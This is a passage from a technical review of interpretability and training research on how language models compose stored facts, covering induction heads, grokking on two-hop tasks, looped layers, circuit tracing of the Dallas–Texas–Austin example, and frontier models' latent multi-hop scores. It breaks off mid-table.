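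The circuit needs three matrices, and each is an outer-product memory. Let p_t be the vector for position t and e(k) the embedding of token k. Let e′(k) be the record "came after k" that the first head writes, v(k) the value that the second head fetches from token k, and u(k) the output vector for k, which the model uses to score k as the next token. Then

first head's key matrix = the sum of p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ over all positions,

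second head's key matrix = the sum of e(k) e′(k)ᵀ over the trigger tokens,

second head's output matrix = the sum of u(k) v(k)ᵀ over all tokens.

If the vectors are nearly orthogonal, the first matrix gives a score of about 1 to the previous position and about 0 to every other. The second gives a score of about 1 when the query is A and the record is "came after A". The third uses the value of B to make B more likely as the next token. Training also has to make the sums large, because in a text of 256 tokens, a score of 1 against 255 zeros gets only about 1% of the attention after softmax, while a score of 10 gets about 99%.

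The model learned the output matrix first, then the second head's keys and then the first head's keys, which is the reverse of the order in which it uses them. The gradient explains why. Suppose that the output matrix starts at zero and all tokens are equally likely to be the answer. One step of gradient descent then adds, for every token k, a multiple of

u(k) × (the average input when k is the right answer − the average input overall)ᵀ.

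At this stage the second head spreads its attention evenly, so its output is an average of the whole text. If B always follows the trigger in some text, B is unusually common there, and the average contains extra v(B) just when B is the right answer. The step therefore adds roughly u(B) v(B)ᵀ, and the head starts to raise the score of whichever token it attends to. Attending more to B then lowers the loss, so training adjusts the second head's keys. Each record these keys match still mixes many tokens, because the first head is also averaging, and training then adjusts the first head to make the records more precise.

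Bietti and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the task, three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, are enough to produce the circuit. Real training takes many small steps and updates all the weights at once, so the theorem does not predict how long the process takes. But it does show how next-token prediction alone can lead one lookup to feed another, because each piece is useful as soon as the piece after it in the network exists.

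### When a stored association competes with the text

After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a safe guess whatever came before, but "Mary" may be a better one if Mary appeared earlier. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) study this conflict in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* by adding noise to the trigger task. Half of the time, they replace the trigger's partner with a generic token that is the same in every text.

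The trained model predicted the generic token about half the time, matching its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the right partner rose to about 0.98. The feed-forward layer had stored the generic association, while attention had learned to look up the partner and to skip places where the generic token followed the trigger.

The generic association also came first in training. In a simplified model with N ordinary tokens, the first gradient step favours the generic token N times more strongly through the feed-forward layer than through attention. Attention needs on the order of N examples before its signal for the generic token stands out from the noise.

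Something similar happens in Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from training. Chen and colleagues applied LASER, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, to the models' feed-forward layers. Any matrix is a sum of outer products of different sizes, and LASER keeps only the largest ones. Given "Madrid is located in", the one-billion-parameter Pythia model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After this truncation, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. Chen and colleagues also tried 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". Without truncation, the model favoured "the" from about step 10 to step 1,000 of training, and began to prefer the right name only after about step 2,000. At step 14,000, the right name was 2.3 times as probable as "the" without truncation and 12.3 times as probable with it.

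The full model's prediction of "the" is not really a mistake, because the model goes on to write "the north of Spain". It also predicts "Spain" immediately if the prompt ends with "in the country of". Truncation therefore seems to have removed a competing prediction to an answer that was already available. Chen and colleagues call this in-context reasoning because the answer depends on more than the last token, but "Spain" does not appear in the prompt, so the model could equally be recalling a single stored fact.

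The gains on harder problems were less consistent. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, with one worked example in the prompt, truncation raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and those of two Llama 3.1 models by 1.0 and 1.4 points. With the standard eight examples, truncation lowered all three models' scores by 0.4 to 2.7 points. Perhaps eight examples are enough to suppress generic continuations on their own, so truncation only does harm.

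### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Recent work mostly rejects the idea that induction heads explain the majority of this learning. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, the model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt.

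Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. Adding that output to a model's computation can make it perform the task with no examples. They disabled each type of head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on 19 tasks. Some heads score fairly high as both types, so the researchers spared the top function-vector heads when disabling induction heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy no more than disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads hurt it badly. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, the fall in loss over a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest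 models, so both groups' findings can be right.

Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, but never the reverse. They speculate that copying helps the model learn the more abstract skill. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this directly by training a one-billion-parameter model in a way that rewarded copying much less. They left a token out of the loss whenever an earlier repetition of a pair of tokens would have let the model copy it, which removed 31.7% of the training signal.

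The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Removing the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference to copying after 5,000 steps. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever matched repeated sequences strongly, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually. Yet the model averaged 19.5% on 34 few-shot tasks like the Cairo one, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it outscored the ordinary model by 22.1% to 15.1%. Evidently, some of the ordinary model's score had come from copying answers from the examples.

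The ordinary model's jump in the fall-in-loss measure also disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens the model could not have copied. The abrupt change reported in 2022 was therefore largely a change in copying. The experiment does not rule out that few-shot learning needs some induction, because some copying remained. Scores were also low on many tasks, with word translation at 4–6%, and results might differ for larger models or harder tasks.

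Induction heads still matter when a model has to reproduce text exactly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that disabling the heads that copy single tokens made models paraphrase passages they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A separate group of heads copies whole words by meaning and handles tasks such as translating a word, which may be part of what Olsson and colleagues saw in their translating head. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that the harm from disabling induction heads kept growing with position in a text of 4,096 tokens, while the harm from disabling function-vector heads levelled off. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) built a copying module into models of 1.7 billion parameters, and the rest of the network formed 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. This fits the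 view that induction heads form because copying helps predict ordinary text.

### Copying and composing

An induction head does not meet the definition of reasoning used here, because its answer is already in the text. Its copying is close to what William James called reproductive thought. But it shares a structure with reasoning, in which an intermediate result from one layer serves as a key in the next, under a rule that works for any pair of tokens.

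Ordinary tests often don't show whether a model has copied a similar example or combined separate pieces of information, because both give the same answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the answers differ. The prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It gives "zud-or-um" as the form for one big zud, and the model must then produce the form for many big wugs. Copying the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um", while combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". The second form isn't in the prompt, and the model can't have memorised it because every prompt has new words and endings. Producing it by combining the definitions therefore counts as reasoning in the sense used here, though only barely.

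Yang and colleagues gave the task to 17 models and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Six models clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia with 12 billion parameters preferred the copied answer, while Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion composed the correct one.

Snapshots of OLMo-2-7B taken during training show that it acquired the ability in stages. Early on, its answer depended mainly on the ending in the nearest example. Somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training, the word in the question ("many") became the stronger influence. The model did better than chance at picking the right form out of four only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. It could reproduce the new word, recall each ending and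 repeat the combinations in the prompt hundreds of billions of tokens before it could put the word and ending together itself. Some but not all other models followed a similar order, and 11 of the 16 training runs that Yang and colleagues examined never reached the study's accuracy criterion.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the copying heads were outweighing a correct answer, as the feed-forward layer did in the trigger task. In a model of 360 million parameters, they penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until those heads paid almost no attention to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the correct form. Models did learn to produce it from further training on artificial documents containing definitions of endings followed by prompts for them, but not from ordinary passages that defined a term and used it later.

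## Joining two memorised facts: small models trained from scratch

Induction heads look things up in the text the model is reading. In the Mount Fuji example, both facts are instead stored in the parameters, and the model has to use the result of the first lookup to find the second fact. To study whether transformers can learn to do this, researchers train small ones from scratch on invented facts. Most use a test from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024).

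### The test

Wang and colleagues made up 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each linking it to another entity chosen at random, which makes 40,000 single facts. They illustrate these with "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", though the actual data use an arbitrary token for each entity and relation. Two facts combine if the first ends with the entity that begins the second. The input for this pair would be the three tokens "Barack", "wife" and "born", and the right output is "1964". Michelle, the bridge entity, is not in the input, and the model must answer without first writing the name, so it has to use latent reasoning.

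All 40,000 facts appear in training on their own. A random 95% of them, called combined facts here, also appear in two-hop examples. The other 5%, called isolated facts, never do. (The usual terms are in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) In the main experiment, the model trained on 273,600 two-hop examples, which is 7.2 per combined fact and about 38% of the combinations those facts allow.

The model can then be tested on new pairs of combined facts, each of which it has already used with other facts, and on pairs of isolated facts, which it has memorised but never had to combine. A model that had learned a general rule for chaining facts should get both right.

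### Generalising long after memorising

The model had eight layers and a GPT-2 design. After about 14,000 training steps it got over 99% of its training examples right, but up to then it had never scored above 9.2% on new pairs of combined facts. Wang and colleagues kept training, and the score came close to 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks. On isolated facts, the model still scored zero after 2 million steps.

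The transformer correctly answered questions that required combining stored facts, even though the answers were not in its training data. This shows that a transformer can learn to compose stored facts through ordinary training.

The delay depends on the ratio of two-hop examples to facts in the training data. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, about 95% of all possible combinations, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. Using more entities at the same ratio did not change the pattern, and neither did using a larger model, though it needed fewer steps. So the late rise in accuracy is emergence during training, if it is emergence at all. These experiments show no sign of a model size at which composition begins.

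Wang and colleagues use efficiency to explain why a model keeps changing after it gets every training example right. A model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts, or 313,600 in all. A model that chains facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the parameters and so favours solutions that need less storage. As this account predicts, the model generalised sooner with stronger weight decay and with more two-hop examples per fact. However, the number of facts is only a rough measure of how much storage a solution needs in a network.

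### Why the second fact is out of reach

Wang and colleagues used two common methods, the logit lens and activation patching, to find out how the model chained facts. The logit lens treats a vector from partway up the network as if it were the final output and shows which token in the vocabulary it most resembles. For activation patching, they ran the model again with one input token changed, copied a single vector from that run into the original run, and checked whether the answer changed.

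The trained model performs the first hop below layer 5 and the second above it. The lower layers combine "Barack" and "wife" and write a representation of Michelle into the residual stream at the position of "wife". The upper layers copy it to the position of "born" and retrieve 1964.

Michelle could already be read from the vector at that position when the model had only memorised its training data, but changing the vector had little effect on the answer. That effect grew during grokking, so the model seems to have learned the first lookup early and taken much longer to learn the second. Until then, it had probably been mapping the three input tokens directly to a memorised answer.

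This explains why a model needs two copies of a fact. It can answer "Michelle, born" from a copy in the lower layers, but to answer "Barack, wife, born" it needs the birth year in the upper layers, because it doesn't identify Michelle until layer 5. Training on two-hop examples puts combined facts in the upper layers, but nothing rewards the model for putting isolated facts there. When a question joins two isolated facts, the model still finds the right bridge entity, but the remaining layers don't contain the second fact.

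A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes each, such as age, and trained a model to compare two entities on an attribute, for example to identify the younger one. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. The model retrieved both values in parallel in its lower layers and compared them in the upper ones, so one copy of each fact was enough. This time the model succeeded on isolated facts, again after grokking.

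In a harder version, the training data omitted some entities' values and gave only some of their comparisons with other entities. The model answered 99.3% of questions correctly and had worked out most of the missing values, although it was never trained to produce them. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two commercial models of the time, received the facts in their prompts and scored at most 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Those models are long out of date, so the comparison matters less than the finding that a network can draw conclusions while it trains and then only has to look them up.

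### Only the second hop fails

Both facts were isolated in the failed composition test, so it could not show directly which hop caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the hops separately. With enough training, their model could use an isolated fact as the first hop, but never as the second. They also removed certain facts from the second hop of every training example while leaving them in the first. The model then failed whenever one of those facts came second, but succeeded when the same fact came first. It had evidently not learned a rule that it could apply to any fact it had memorised.

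The first hop is easier because a transformer computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. "Born" comes after "wife", so the vector at "wife" is the same whether the input is a single fact or a two-hop question. Training on single facts about Barack's wife therefore also trains the first hop of the two-hop question.

Ye and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to use an entity that can be read from its internal state. When their model had only memorised its data and could not yet combine facts, the logit lens already recovered the correct bridge entity 92.1% of the time for combined facts. As the model began to generalise, its vectors for the same bridge entity, reached from different starting points, moved closer together. This makes sense for an associative memory, since the second lookup needs a consistent key. Ye and colleagues think this clustering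 is necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also learn how to use the key.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a similar model for 3.5 million steps and again found the bridge entity at layer 5, at the position of the first relation. They then examined what the upper layers learn from single facts. The model has already found the answer to "Michelle, born" by layer 5, so the upper layers only need to convert it into an output.

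They checked this by blocking attention in three layers at a time. Blocking attention from "born" to "Michelle" in layers 6 to 8 hardly changed the model's accuracy on single facts. Blocking attention from "born" to "wife" in the same layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions nearly to zero. Blocking the lower layers reduced accuracy on single facts but hardly affected two-hop questions. Training on single facts therefore doesn't train the upper layers to do what two-hop questions require of them.

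Zhang and colleagues also gave the upper layers that practice by feeding them isolated facts as pairs of internal vectors, one for the entity and one for the relation. They added no new two-hop examples, yet the model became considerably better at using isolated facts as second hops. This is good evidence that the lack of practice was the cause.

### Using the same layers twice

Another remedy is to make both hops use the same layers. Wang and colleagues had tried this by giving the top four layers the same parameters as the bottom four, and their model slowly learned to combine isolated facts. Zhang and colleagues did the same and report these scores, in percent:

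| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| combined | combined | about 100 | 100 |
| isolated | combined | over 80 | 97 |
| combined | isolated | about 0 | 97 |
| isolated | isolated | about 0 | 84 |

The scores seem to depend on the setup. In an appendix, the shared model scored only 80% and 60% on the two kinds of question where the first fact was isolated, and a model with a more modern design scored 54% when both facts were isolated. On sentences based on Wikidata, a database of real facts, the GPT-style model with shared layers scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

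Sharing layers also changes the form of the intermediate result, so that the same layers can use the output of the first lookup as a key. In the ordinary model, the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the vector that layer 1 produces when it reads that entity as input, meaning the two were nearly at right angles. With shared layers, the similarity was 0.81, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

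In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) ran the text through the same four-layer block several times. The model learned to combine isolated facts after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two loops, never scored above zero. The looped model succeeded with isolated facts only once it was nearly perfect on combined ones, so grokking had a third stage here. With extra loops, models could also answer questions with more hops than any in their training, although too many loops made their answers worse.

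Looping doesn't always work so well. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two separate sets of 500 entities, with two-hop training examples from only one of them. Their looped model scored 71.1% on new combinations from that set and 8.3% on combinations from the other. Yet after the first loop, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both sets. The errors arose because the vector at that point only loosely resembled the entity's embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Replacing about half of the vector with the embedding of its most probable token raised accuracy to nearly 100% on both sets without retraining.

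Looping therefore makes the second fact available when the model needs it, but only encourages the first lookup to return a usable key. (Fu and colleagues also trained on just two two-hop examples per fact, compared with 7.2 in the original experiment, which may account for some of the low scores.)

### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data instead. They trained models on single facts without any two-hop examples, which normally leads to failure, but added "identity bridge" examples, in which the input and the correct output are the same bridge entity, so that "Japan" is followed by "Japan". The models then answered almost all two-hop questions correctly when the data had one first-hop relation. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine, in a GPT-2-style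 model and in three more modern designs.

To see why such trivial examples help, Lin and colleagues studied a one-layer model that attends equally to every token. Each input token gives a score to each possible output, and the model picks the output with the highest total. The scores below come from an example in their proof, with names added and some very small terms omitted.

| Input token | Japan | Other countries | Tokyo | Other capitals |
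|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Fuji | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| country | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| capital | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

These scores give the right answer to every training example. "Mount Fuji, country" gives Japan 1.5 and Tokyo 0. "Japan, capital" gives Tokyo 2 and Japan 1, and "Japan" alone gives Japan 2 and Tokyo 1. For the two-hop question "Mount Fuji, country, capital", which is not in the training data, Tokyo gets 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1. Japan and the other capitals get 0.5 each, so Tokyo has the highest score.

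Tokyo wins because Mount Fuji gives it a score of 0.5, although no training example required this. Mount Fuji's row is exactly half of Japan's. Gradient descent tends to find tables built from as few separate patterns as possible, and the identity examples make Japan's row score both Japan and Tokyo. Mount Fuji also has to score Japan, so reusing Japan's pattern avoids adding another one, and that pattern includes the link to Tokyo. Without the identity examples, Japan only has to score Tokyo and Mount Fuji only has to score Japan, so they have no pattern to share. Lin and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that the model answers every two-hop question correctly when trained with the identity examples and enough entities, and gets every one wrong without the identity examples.

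But the model never looks up Japan when it answers. Without "country" in the question, "Mount Fuji, capital" still produces Tokyo, with a score of 1.5. Training has combined the two facts into a direct link, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. They also found signs of such links in large pretrained models. A direct link probably fails with more relations because Mount Fuji is then linked to several answers, and adding up separate scores does little to choose between them. Starting with smaller parameters or using stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy in the GPT-2-style model. These changes also brought the vector for "Mount Fuji, country" closer to the one for "Japan", as chaining the two facts would require.

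### Exposure to combined facts

Most of these experiments use strings of arbitrary tokens. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, instead used English biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had attributes such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers divided the people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy came from their own group. After training on plain biographies, models answered about 97% of questions about single facts and about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly on the two-hop questions.

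Karmim and colleagues then added extra text about one group to the pretraining data, in nine formats. After further training on questions about some members of that group, the best model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining members. For the other group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1–2% in every format, even though the best model still recalled 82% of the single facts about them.

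The 76% may reflect recall more than composition. The added text covered the exposed group, including the people in the test, so the model could have memorised "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" during pretraining. The results for different formats support this explanation. Sentences that left out the friend's name raised the score to 54% on their own, while sentences that included it, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", left it at 2%. When the name is included, the model can predict Ashford from the facts it has stored about Delia Crane, without linking Ashford to Marcus. Scores on three-hop questions, which the added text did not cover, stayed at 1–2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

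Longer chains need far more examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. The models could learn all of them, but the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the training data they needed grew exponentially. Training on short chains before longer ones reduced the data needed but did not stop its exponential growth. The number of possible questions grows in a similar way. With 20 relations per entity, 40,000 single facts make 800,000 two-hop questions and 16 million three-hop ones.

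It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models. They train on text in which related facts often appear close together, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether such text could replace explicit two-hop examples. If it can't, and the layers work as they do in these small models, a large model should be much better at combining well-known facts, which many writers use in passing, than facts that appeared in its training text only on their own.

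## Two-step factual questions in large language models

Unlike the small models trained on invented facts, a large language model learns from ordinary text, where Dallas, Texas and Austin often appear together. If it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it may have looked up Texas and then its capital, or it may have only recalled a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

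### Early evidence

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models often answered both single-hop questions correctly but got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called the share of such failures the compositionality gap.

A score can't show how a model reached its correct answers, so researchers began looking for the bridge entity inside the network. In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues found that models often recalled the bridge entity internally, but the evidence that they then used it for a second lookup was weaker and depended on the type of question.

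Later that year, Eden Biran and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Hopping Too Late*. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, a model often retrieves the right bridge entity, but its later layers don't use it. If Texas only appears in a late layer, the computation may already have passed the layers that store its capital. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, and models then answered more questions correctly. The small models had the same trouble with isolated facts.

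### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, completes the sentence about Dallas. Their account is the most detailed one of a single question.

A single unit in a feed-forward layer usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for the feed-forward layers, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the other features and the final output. They drew the result as a graph and grouped similar features by hand.

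In the graph for this prompt, the Dallas features activated a group of Texas features, and features for "state" also contributed somewhat. The word "capital" activated features that make the names of capitals more likely in general. Together, the Texas features and these "say a capital" features made Austin more likely. This second step looks a lot like the way two blended lookups pick out Paris in Nichani and colleagues' attention-only design. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use two lookups and a shortcut at once.

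The graph describes the replacement model, which doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. Normally Claude gives Austin a probability of 98%. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), both capitals of other states.

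They then replaced the intermediate step. A similar prompt about Oakland gave them a set of California features. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They did the same with features from prompts about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

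| Features replacing Texas | Strength applied | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers, and presumably no training text calls Constantinople the capital of the place where Dallas is. The second lookup evidently works with whatever replaces Texas. Lindsey and colleagues note that the features for places other than US states, which may fit less naturally into this circuit, had to be activated more strongly.

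This is strong evidence that a large model can do two lookups in a row, but little evidence of how often it does. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes when nobody interferes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published examples are successes. That quarter is not the share of questions on which the model takes two steps. Even in the successful cases, they see only a small part of what the model does. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model computes them. It is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work at a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

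### Answers with no sign of a bridge

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested models on a broader set of 18 two-step tasks, and their results suggest that the Dallas example shows only one of two common patterns. The tasks included finding the birth year of a film's director, giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, and doubling the sum of a number and 100. Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by a new case.

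They mainly studied a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, and examined its internals only on cases where it could do each step separately. At each layer, they used the logit lens to see how highly the intermediate result ranked among all tokens in the vocabulary.

On the Spanish task, the English opposite rose in the ranking partway through the layers, before the Spanish word did. On the film task, the model produced the correct birth year with no detectable trace of the director. In 82% of individual cases, the intermediate result either ranked first or second at some layer or never reached the top ten. Accuracy was only slightly different on tasks where intermediate results were more visible, so the model can answer correctly with or without a visible intermediate result.

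The arrangement of the embeddings predicted much better which route the model took. In some tasks, adding the same vector to the embedding of any input gives something close to the output vector for its answer. The model can then handle "birth year of the film's director" as one relation, without first identifying the director. The better such a single shift fitted a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse, the fit accounted for about 65% of the variation in the strength of that trace (r² = 0.65). The relationship was about as strong in several other models.

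The logit lens can miss an intermediate result that the model stores in an unusual form. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second way of reading the vectors, and by changing the vectors to see whether the answers changed.

They also measured the compositionality gap in models of many sizes, using four of the tasks. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The improvements got smaller as the models grew, with none between the 70-billion Llama model and the instruction-tuned version of the 405-billion one. By this measure, larger models are better at combining facts, but the ability does not suddenly appear at any particular size.

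### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model answers a question one hop at a time, each bridge entity should appear before whatever depends on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Its main tool, Patchscopes, copies a vector from the question into a placeholder in a different prompt and lets the model continue. If the model then writes "Texas", the vector presumably contained information about Texas.

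On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable in Llama 3 before the answer, as expected. It first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the question's subject, while the answer first appeared at layer 10.1, at the final position. On four-hop questions, however, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

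They explain it as broad recall followed by selection. Early feed-forward layers retrieve many associated facts at once, including some that belong to later hops, and attention in deeper layers selects those that fit the question. Early recall of the answer is then rather like a hunch. They found that this early recall had more influence in the weaker model and on questions with more hops.

Their counts of right and wrong answers also fit this account. Among questions for which Llama 3 knew every single fact, it answered 59% of those with two hops, 41% of those with three and 41% of those with four. If the model had to complete every hop in order, a fourth hop should have made the questions harder. (GPT-J's share did keep falling, from 44% to 27% to 19%.)

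This result has several limitations. Inversion is less clear in GPT-J, where the answer to four-hop questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average and the first bridge entity at 5.4, though these averages cover only 42 questions. The analysis also includes only questions that the model answered correctly, which favours cases where it guessed correctly. A question that ends by asking for a capital already narrows the options, so an early trace of the answer may partly reflect a good guess. Finding an entity in a vector also doesn't prove that the model uses it, as the small models showed.

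This study found no inversion on two-hop questions, so it doesn't contradict the Dallas example. It does suggest that models don't answer questions with more hops by just extending the same process.

### Removing the shortcuts

To find out how much models depend on shortcuts, Sohee Yang and colleagues tried asking questions that don't allow any. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), a follow-up to their first study, they left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text, or whose answer a model could guess.

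The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. One guess is that models learn to combine facts mainly from text that does so in passing. Writers may often go from a place or person to a country and then to a fact about that country, but rarely use a year in this way.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) excluded shortcuts by fine-tuning existing models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on made-up facts. The models could combine two of these facts if they wrote out the intermediate step. They could also do it without writing out that step if the two facts had appeared together in training or were both in the prompt. Otherwise they failed completely, much like the small models with isolated facts.

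### Birth years at 8 billion parameters

Language models can struggle with two-hop questions even when the prompt contains all the facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, each with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of good-quality web text. Some were transformers, and others replaced attention with mechanisms that need less compute. The largest runs cost roughly $100,000 each.

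The test consists of seven short sentences. Three give birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three more link new people to the first three, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model has to complete the last sentence, "Bob was born in the year of". The names and years are random, so associations from training can't help. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

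With no other text in the prompt, the models scored at least 99.1% on a version that stated the year directly. On the two-hop version, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of chance. Those transformers reached about 50%, which is what a model would score if it worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, changing the wording, or using other kinds of fact made no noticeable difference.

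This is surprising because the order of the sentences should make the task easier. By the time the model reads that Bob and Ann share a birth year, it has already seen Ann's. It could look up 1987 then and attach it to the sentence about Bob, so the final question would need only one more lookup. An induction circuit does something similar when it attaches a record of one token to the token after it.

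Allen-Zhu's best 8-billion-parameter transformer was otherwise competitive, scoring about the same on ten standard tests as Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on about 15 times as many tokens. Allen-Zhu concludes that the ability develops late when models train on general text, and that developers should add simple multi-hop examples early in pretraining.

The result comes close to emergence in the 2022 sense, since the transformers with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters were near chance and the largest ones were not. But it covers only three sizes, and the ability had barely appeared in the largest. It also raises some doubt about whether smaller models combine the two steps when they answer two-hop questions about real facts. The Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters correctly answered 28% of the combinations for which it knew both steps. Direct associations may explain many of those correct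 answers, because they can help with films and parks but not with random names.

### Frontier models

The largest commercial models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required models to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. The facts in each question are largely unrelated, so models are unlikely to have memorised a link between them. Greenblatt also chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

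These are some of the scores, in percent. "Filler" means that the prompt continued after the question by counting from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

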